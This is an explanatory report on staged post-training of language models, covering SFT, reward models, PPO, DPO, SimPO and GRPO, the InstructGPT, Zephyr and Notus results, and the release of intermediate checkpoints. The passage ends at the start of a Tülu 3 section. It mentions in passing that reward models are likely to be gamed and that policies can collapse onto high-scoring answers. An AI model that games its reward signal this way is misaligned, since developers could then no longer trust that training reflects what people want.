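# Staged alignment pipelines: from base model to supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, and the release of intermediate checkpoints

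## The three stages and how InstructGPT established them

A developer first trains a language model to predict text in a very large collection of documents. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, called post-training, which the developers of most open language models do in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons between answers, so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. A stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often follows.

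Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, and a saved copy of those weights is a stage checkpoint. Some developers publish the checkpoints from every stage, as the Allen Institute for AI did with its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Others publish only the final model, or no weights at all. The final model combines the effects of every stage, so it is hard for outsiders who have only that model to tell which stage produced a given behaviour.

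Practitioners usually trace the staged pattern to InstructGPT, a family of models OpenAI described in March 2022. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast episode with written notes, treats InstructGPT as the first canonical recipe. The explanation for the order of its steps starts with how a base model responds to instructions.

### A base model and a prompt

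A base model is trained to continue documents, so it treats an instruction as the start of a document, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives several examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more writing assignments. When given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, it wrote the recipe's next line, with the oven temperature and baking time. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate a point, but they did not select among the outputs. Both continuations are reasonable predictions, because writing assignments on the web tend to come in lists and recipes tend to include baking instructions.

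Base models often have the ability to answer anyway. One prompt in the paper was a question about the purpose of a list in a short piece of Python code. The GPT-3 sample shown is a set of multiple-choice options, but Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 answers the question in about half of its samples. Users can also get a base model to perform a task by including a few solved examples in the prompt, a technique known as few-shot prompting. Post-training makes the model produce the useful continuation reliably without such help. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as one of selection. They write that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

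### Supervised fine-tuning

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, write

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

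where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written before position $t$. SFT raises this probability for a set $D$ of example answers. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the loss that training lowers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but on different documents, and developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. If the model gives probability 0.5 to the example's next token, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At probability 0.9, it adds 0.11.

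This simplicity has drawbacks. The loss weights every token of the example equally, so it can penalise a harmless synonym as much as a wrong digit that ruins the answer. It also includes no bad answers, so their probability falls only because probabilities must add up to one. Somebody also has to write the examples, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one. This is a large part of the case for a second stage.

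### The reward model

In the second stage, as Rafailov and colleagues lay out the standard pipeline, the SFT model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers assume a latent reward $r(x,y)$ for every answer and a rule, the Bradley–Terry model, that links rewards to choices:

$$P(\text{people prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

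where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

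$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

### The KL penalty and the reference policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) to write answers that score well. Score alone is a poor target, so the objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

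The second part is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution and grows as the distributions move apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual training algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and changes the weights in small, bounded steps.

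The SFT checkpoint enters this stage twice. One copy supplies the starting weights $\pi_\theta$, which training then changes. A second copy stays frozen as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (In the standard pipeline it has already done a third job, since it wrote the answers that people compared.)

How much the reference matters follows from the exact solution of the objective, which has a closed form:

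$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best possible policy is the reference, reweighted by reward. An answer that the reference almost never gives needs an enormous reward to become common.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. The weights $\exp(r/\beta)$ are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The table compares a reference that rarely produces C with one where SFT has raised the probability of C to 20%.

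| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference without SFT | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Optimal policy from that reference | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Reference after SFT | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Optimal policy from that reference | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

For the first reference the products are 0.60, 1.06 and 0.074, which sum to 1.73, and C ends at about 4%. For the second they are 0.60, 0.54 and 1.48, which sum to 2.62, and C ends at about 56%. The rewards and the penalty are the same in both cases.

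A developer could try to skip SFT by weakening the penalty. With $\beta = 0.25$, the first reference gives C about 58%. But the resulting policy diverges from its reference by 2.3, compared with 0.37 in the SFT case, so it has moved much further from the text on which the reward model is trustworthy. SFT helped here because the example answers resembled C, but if they had resembled A, it would have made the best answer even less likely.

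The closed form for the optimum contains the reference, so a better reference gives a better optimum. The starting weights don't appear in it, but good ones help training reach the optimum, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples. If answer C has probability 0.01, a batch of 16 samples includes it about 15% of the time, compared with 97% if its probability is 0.20.

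### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs several networks in memory and constant sampling. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the same comparisons without a separate reward model. They took the closed-form solution and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained model in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss on pairs of answers, which is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

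$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l)\big].$$

Here $\rho_w = \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ compares the trained model's probability for the preferred answer with the reference model's, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty, no longer a separate term, remains implicit through the reference model in the two denominators.

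In an example with one pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model starts as a copy of the reference, and both models give the chosen and rejected answers a log-probability of −50 each. Both ratios are 1, the margin inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. After some training, the trained model's log-probability is −48 for the chosen answer and −53 for the rejected one. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The pair also has less weight in training than before, because the gradient includes a factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38. This factor gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

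The loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen to −52 and the rejected one's to −57, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely than at the start.

DPO also needs a supervised starting point. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference when they have it. For public preference datasets generated by a model that is unavailable, they first train a reference model to maximise the likelihood of the chosen answers, which amounts to SFT on those answers.

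### On-policy data and checkable rewards

PPO and DPO also differ in where the training answers come from. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of the model being trained; off-policy answers come from anywhere else, such as a human writer, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues base their survey on this distinction. Off-policy answers can show a model behaviour it would not yet produce by itself, while on-policy answers expose the mistakes it makes. PPO is on-policy, while SFT and ordinary DPO are off-policy. Even when DPO's preference pairs come from the SFT checkpoint, they stay fixed as the model changes.

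Some tasks don't need a learned reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or running tests on the code, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. According to Interconnects, the Tülu 3 paper coined the name.

A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO estimates how well the model should do on a prompt with a further network, the value model. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the rest:

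$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before GRPO can make it solve that problem often. It may not need SFT to reach that point, since DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model in its R1-Zero experiment of January 2025.

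### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI say that their three steps follow earlier work from 2019 and 2020, which had used the method to continue text in a given style and to summarise. They applied the steps more broadly, to whatever customers typed into the company's programming interface (API), using models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments.

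| Step | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Typed by customers | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

The number of demonstrations somewhat overstates the amount of human-written data in the first step. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team turned each set into multiple training examples by varying which worked examples it included. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractor-written prompts. By contrast, each ranking yields many comparisons, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine.

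Demonstrations came first because the project had no suitable prompts. Customers of the plain GPT-3 API usually typed the openings of documents rather than instructions, since GPT-3 did not follow instructions well. So the contractors wrote their own instructions and answered them. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on those answers by SFT alone and released it in the API as a beta in early 2021. Customers gave this model instructions, and OpenAI used their prompts in the later steps. The comparisons also depended on SFT, because most of the ranked answers came from supervised models. If contractors had ranked GPT-3's outputs instead, they would often have had to choose between two continuations that listed more writing assignments rather than completing the one given.

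#### Which SFT checkpoint to keep

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual test of when to stop training, was lowest after one epoch and rose from there. But the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings kept improving, so the team chose the final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. The loss and the ratings can disagree because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one contractor's exact wording, which doesn't matter to a reader.

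These 16-epoch models are the SFT baselines in the paper's comparisons, but PPO started from a different model. The team trained that model with two epochs of SFT, mixing in 10% pretraining text, and used it both as PPO's starting weights and as its KL reference, with $\beta = 0.02$. They tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining text, and only the 10% setting stood out, though performance after PPO did not seem very sensitive to the choice. The best supervised assistant and the best starting point for the next stage may therefore be different checkpoints, which is easy to miss in a pipeline diagram with a single SFT box.

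The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy size because training one with 175 billion parameters was unstable. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for the model to do better.

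#### What people preferred

Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. As the theory would suggest, GPT-3 ranked lowest, followed by prompted GPT-3, SFT and then PPO. InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline about 73% of the time, which is the paper's most direct measure of what training on comparisons added to training on demonstrations.

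Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have favoured InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and with contractors who had produced no training data, and the results held. A remaining objection is that the contractors rewarded helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 responded with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT offered advice on concealment and bribery. When instructed to be biased, the 175-billion-parameter PPO models were more toxic than GPT-3, and the SFT model was less so. InstructGPT also kept some of the older behaviour. Given the zucchini recipe, it first wrote the baking line, as GPT-3 had, and then produced a shopping list with quantities that do not appear in the recipe.

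These stages took far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the 175-billion-parameter SFT model and 60 for the final PPO model, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

#### The alignment tax

The preference stage also hurt performance on several public benchmarks, where the PPO models scored below GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance a model loses on other tasks when it is trained to behave as people want. They worried about it partly because a large tax would give developers a motive to use unaligned models. The table shows some of their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The first four rows come from few-shot prompts, and the last from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

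| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common-sense completion (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

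In reading comprehension and translation, SFT lowered scores by a few points and plain PPO by many more. The large gain in truthful and informative answers also came with PPO. On DROP without few-shot examples, however, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so most of the loss came at the supervised stage. Comparing the SFT and PPO scores also doesn't cleanly isolate PPO's effect, because the SFT scores presumably come from the 16-epoch baseline, and PPO started from the other SFT run.

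One conceivable remedy is to raise $\beta$, so that the KL penalty keeps the model closer to where it began. Ouyang and colleagues tested this, and it did not work. With the 1.3-billion model they raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its default, and used GPT-3 itself as the reference. Reward fell sharply and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. (Dropping the penalty was no better. Contractors' ratings were poor at $\beta = 0$ and at $\beta = 2$, and peaked at around 0.01 to 0.02.)

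What did work was to keep pretraining during PPO. The team added a third term to the objective, the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

with $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. They named the variant PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in the paper means this version unless it says otherwise. A plausible reason for its success is that the KL penalty acts only on answers to customers' prompts, where translation and reading comprehension rarely come up, while pretraining text exercises those skills directly. Contractors liked the outputs about as much as before. The remedy roughly doubled training time, though, and it left DROP and translation below GPT-3 and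 gave back part of the gain on TruthfulQA.

#### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published samples of the models' outputs on public benchmarks and the instructions it gave contractors, and customers could use InstructGPT models through the API. It did not publish the demonstrations, the rankings, or the weights of GPT-3, either SFT run, the reward model or the final policies. Ouyang and colleagues note that open release makes harmful uses hard to limit, while an API lets its owner restrict and monitor use but reduces transparency and concentrates power. They do not discuss intermediate checkpoints separately. Outside researchers could read the SFT scores, but they could not test the SFT model or use the two-epoch checkpoint to measure how much of the alignment tax came from PPO.

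## Zephyr: testing whether preference training needs a supervised stage

Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a supervised model, and outsiders could not rerun their pipeline without the supervised stage because OpenAI kept the weights and data private. In October 2023 a team at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, ran a similar pipeline on public models and data, and also tried it without that stage. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting chat model, built from Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral AI.

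### The pipeline

Zephyr follows InstructGPT's order of stages but uses larger models in place of human contractors. For SFT the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so a first model trained on the whole set also learned their quirks. It made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out the unwanted responses and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

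The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 scored the answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The team used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which gave more varied and harder pairs than always picking the worst. These answers are off-policy, since Zephyr's SFT model wrote none of them. DPO then started from the SFT checkpoint and used a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, with $\beta = 0.1$. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

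Tunstall and colleagues relied mainly on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of wins. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model ten times larger and trained on human feedback, scored 6.86 and 92.66%. Newer models have long since outscored both models. GPT-4 also ranked the answers used to train Zephyr, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it.

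### What happened without SFT

The team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins, with standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

Skipping SFT clearly hurt performance here. The benefit of adding DPO is less clear than the paper suggests. Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain is 0.42 points, well within the error. They also write that more SFT on the preferred answers made no difference, but both scores fell.

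That extra SFT run helps to explain the MT-Bench gain. It used only the preferred answers from UltraFeedback, so if DPO had helped just by showing the model more good answers, extra SFT should have helped too. However, the two runs probably differed in more than the loss. The paper gives a peak learning rate (which scales each weight update) of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, so the second round of SFT may have changed the model much more.

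When the team read the DPO-only model's answers, they found that it struggled with the chat template, the fixed layout of markers that separates system instructions, user messages and assistant answers. One MT-Bench question is what position you hold in a race after overtaking the second runner. The DPO-only model answered correctly, in the same words as the model trained with both stages, but it had not learned to stop and went on to print markers for one empty turn after another.

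The form of the DPO loss may explain this, though the paper does not test it. DPO trains the model on what distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one. In the usual set-up, both answers use the same template and end with the same marker. Suppose the base model gives this marker a probability of 0.01 after either answer, and training raises it to 0.5. Each answer's log-ratio to the reference rises by $\log 50 = 3.9$, so the two increases cancel and the loss does not change. In SFT, the same improvement cuts the marker's contribution to the loss from 4.6 to 0.7.

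In the paper's appendix, Tunstall and colleagues call SFT "a required step before DPO", a broader claim than their evidence supports. The ablation covers one base model, one preference dataset, one template and one epoch at a low learning rate. They also write that models without SFT cannot learn from feedback at all, but they give no score for Mistral 7B before post-training, so readers can't tell whether DPO alone improved it. With DPO alone, the model scores 4.76 on MT-Bench, well above the 2.75 they list for StableLM-Tuned-α, a model of the same size that did have SFT. A useful further test would be to teach the template with a small set of examples and then apply DPO. If this recovered most of the lost performance, that would suggest the model had mainly needed to learn the format, rather than the rest of what UltraChat teaches.

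*Role of SFT in RL Tuning of Qwen2.5*, a Stanford student project, compared DPO with and without SFT on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. SFT made training steadier and the model better at following instructions, but the author suspects that a rewritten loss and a reduced limit on answer length hurt the DPO-only run, so the project adds little evidence. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that a base model can learn from rewards without SFT, though it used on-policy reinforcement learning with checkable answers. These results support SFT before DPO as a sensible default, particularly when the base model does not know the chat format, but they don't establish that preference training always needs it.

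### Overfitting that did not hurt

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which Tunstall and colleagues took as a sign of strong overfitting. More DPO training still improved its benchmark results. The released Zephyr, trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval, up from 7.00 and 86.07% with a single DPO epoch. Most of the AlpacaEval gain over SFT came after the model had fitted its training pairs. However, both benchmarks use GPT-4 as the judge, so their scores may not reflect harm from fitting GPT-4's preferences too closely.

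The amount of SFT also affected DPO. When the SFT model had trained for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the results worse. Ouyang and colleagues had likewise started PPO from a lightly trained SFT model.

### Notus and the published SFT checkpoint

Hugging Face released the SFT model separately from the finished assistant. The *Model Card for Mistral 7B SFT β* identifies it as the model that DPO turned into Zephyr-7B-β, the version with the scores above. The company also published zephyr-7b-sft-full, an SFT model trained with its public recipe from the same base model and the same 200,000 dialogues. Other developers could start from either SFT model and run only the preference stage.

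Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, used zephyr-7b-sft-full to test a change in the preference data. Its staff had noticed that some UltraFeedback answers had an overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. They replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as described in Argilla's *Introducing Notus*. This changed the preferred answer in about half of the pairs. Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs using Zephyr's DPO recipe.

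Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.42% on AlpacaEval, compared with Zephyr's 7.34 and 90.60%. The AlpacaEval gap is smaller than the standard error of about one point, though Argilla presents it as a win. Perhaps more interestingly, changing half of the preferred answers made little difference. If the two models had not started from the same SFT model, a better dataset could have offset a worse SFT model and produced similar scores.

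Argilla also kept Zephyr's chat template because the SFT checkpoint it started from had learned that format. Another version, *notus 7b v1 lora*, started from the same checkpoint but used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The comparison between Notus and Zephyr may be slightly less controlled than Argilla describes. Argilla says the two differ only in their preference dataset and that Zephyr started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, but Hugging Face names a different SFT model as Zephyr's starting point. If Hugging Face is right, the two assistants started from similar but separately trained checkpoints.

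The weights stored under a repository's name can change. The commit history of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full* goes back to November 2023 and shows four new training runs between 8 and 10 January 2024. Someone who downloaded the model in December could therefore have started from different weights than someone who downloaded it in February. For an exact comparison, both need to specify the revision they used.

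### SimPO and a fair comparison of objectives

By 2024 researchers had proposed many alternatives to DPO, often testing them on different models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared nine preference objectives, including their own, from common starting checkpoints. SimPO removes the reference policy. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens under the model being trained, and it aims for the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

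$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by length matters: without it, the models produced long, repetitive text.

Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match the probabilities a model uses to generate text, which DPO's score may not do. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer are both 50 tokens long, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −50. After DPO training, the model gives them −55 and −52. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (5 + 2) = 0.7$, so DPO's score ranks the pair correctly even though the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Meng and colleagues found that the preferred answer had the lower average log-probability in almost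 half of the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly.

Under SimPO, the SFT checkpoint supplies only the starting weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model trained without a reference model is freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues found that their models diverged fairly little from the SFT model, which they attribute partly to a low learning rate and varied data. They accept that a model could in principle degenerate while reaching a low loss. The savings over DPO were modest in their tests, at about 20% of running time and 10% of memory per GPU. They add that DPO could use as little memory if developers ran the reference model's calculations separately.

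The study had four settings. Each Base setting started from a base model after SFT on UltraChat, as in Zephyr, and each Instruct setting started from an assistant that its developer had already released.

| Setting | Starting checkpoint | Trained by | Source of the preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | zephyr-7b-sft-full | Hugging Face | UltraFeedback |
| Llama-3-Base | Llama 3 8B after SFT | Meng and colleagues | UltraFeedback |
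| Mistral-Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Mistral AI | Answers from the starting checkpoint |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meta | Answers from the starting checkpoint |

The paper reads as if the team had trained both Base checkpoints, but the Mistral one came from Hugging Face. Meng and colleagues call all four starting points SFT models for simplicity, though they could not tell whether the Instruct models had already had preference training. They sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from each Instruct model and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst.

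The next table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for answer length. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo rather than text-davinci-003, so the percentages are much lower than Zephyr's.

| Objective | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
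| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

SimPO scores highest in every setting, but comparing scores across settings can make DPO look better. SimPO scored 22.0% from Llama-3-Base, while DPO scored 26.8% from Mistral-Instruct. Llama 3 Instruct scored 26.0% before any of this training, more than any objective achieved from Llama-3-Base. The gap between Base and Instruct does not measure the effect of the starting checkpoint alone, because the preference pairs also changed.

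Starting every method from the same checkpoint isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Meng and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the learning rate, so they tuned it separately for each method, and they suspect that earlier studies tuned their baselines too little. Their own search still favoured SimPO over DPO, since it covered twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. ORPO complicates the comparison further because its loss includes an SFT term, so it can train a base model directly. Meng and colleagues report better results when they started it from the SFT checkpoints, but the Mistral-Base entry appears to be a model that ORPO's developers released, which may not share the other models' starting point.

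The study also found that preference training from the same starting checkpoint lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Mistral-Base SFT model scored 28.1%, compared with 21.8% after DPO and 22.2% after SimPO. By contrast, Tunstall and colleagues had illustrated the benefits of DPO with a single investment sum that Zephyr's SFT model got wrong and the DPO model got right, an example they describe as cherry-picked. Later researchers tried to adapt SimPO to mathematical reasoning, for example in *MDPO* (2025).

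Scores on TruthfulQA rose instead, from 40.4% to 53.1% with DPO. Meng and colleagues suggest this happened because the preference data contained examples that emphasise truthfulness. But Argilla, citing researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, warns that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may come from training on the test questions.

### Checkpoints published as a better base

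These SFT models could serve as starting points without a special label. Some developers release checkpoints specifically for further training, which are called better-base models in this report.

The name comes from agi-css' *better-base*, which the developers of the alignment method Stable Alignment released in May 2023. Their method trains a model on simulated social interactions instead of using a reward model, which they considered likely to be gamed.

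agi-css' *Model Card for Better Base LM* describes the checkpoint as the "very beginning" of the project. It is Meta's LLaMA after instruction tuning, and the card lists two improvements: a cleaned version of the Alpaca instruction dataset, with many errors fixed, and added training on code. agi-css' *Model Card for So(cially)-Good LM*, for the finished model, gives the rest of the order. SFT started from better-base, and Stable Alignment started from the resulting SFT model. So better-base had already learned from example answers before the stage that its developers call SFT, and "base" refers to its place in their pipeline. The cards report no test of whether later training works better from this checkpoint than from plain LLaMA.

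Ordinary SFT checkpoints have been reused more visibly. Princeton NLP released the SimPO study's Llama-3-Base starting point as *Llama 3 Base 8B SFT*, and Hugging Face has listed 22 models fine-tuned from it and 18,409 downloads in one month. The group also released trained baselines, including *Mistral 7B Base SFT DPO*, so other researchers can test the same DPO model rather than train a new one. Neither model card documents the training, and both refer to the project's repository for details.

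More detailed documentation makes a checkpoint easier to build on. In *d24 v6 sft*, the Hugging Face user sfanm lists the pretraining, intermediate training and SFT behind a 757-million-parameter model, and reports removing all 7,473 GSM8K training problems from the SFT data. A developer who later trains the model on those problems can rule out that it saw them during SFT, though it may have seen them in an earlier stage.

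## Tülu 3: publishing the checkpoint of every post-training stage

The public SFT checkpoints behind Notus and the SimPO study let outsiders rerun one stage of post-training. In November 2024 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the weights from three stages, with the data and code for each. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the recipe, which applies SFT, DPO and then RLVR to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, first with 8 and 70 billion parameters and later with 405 billion. According to Nathan Lambert's launch post, also titled *Tülu 3*, the target was the assistants Meta had made from the same base models.

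### Choosing prompts and removing test questions

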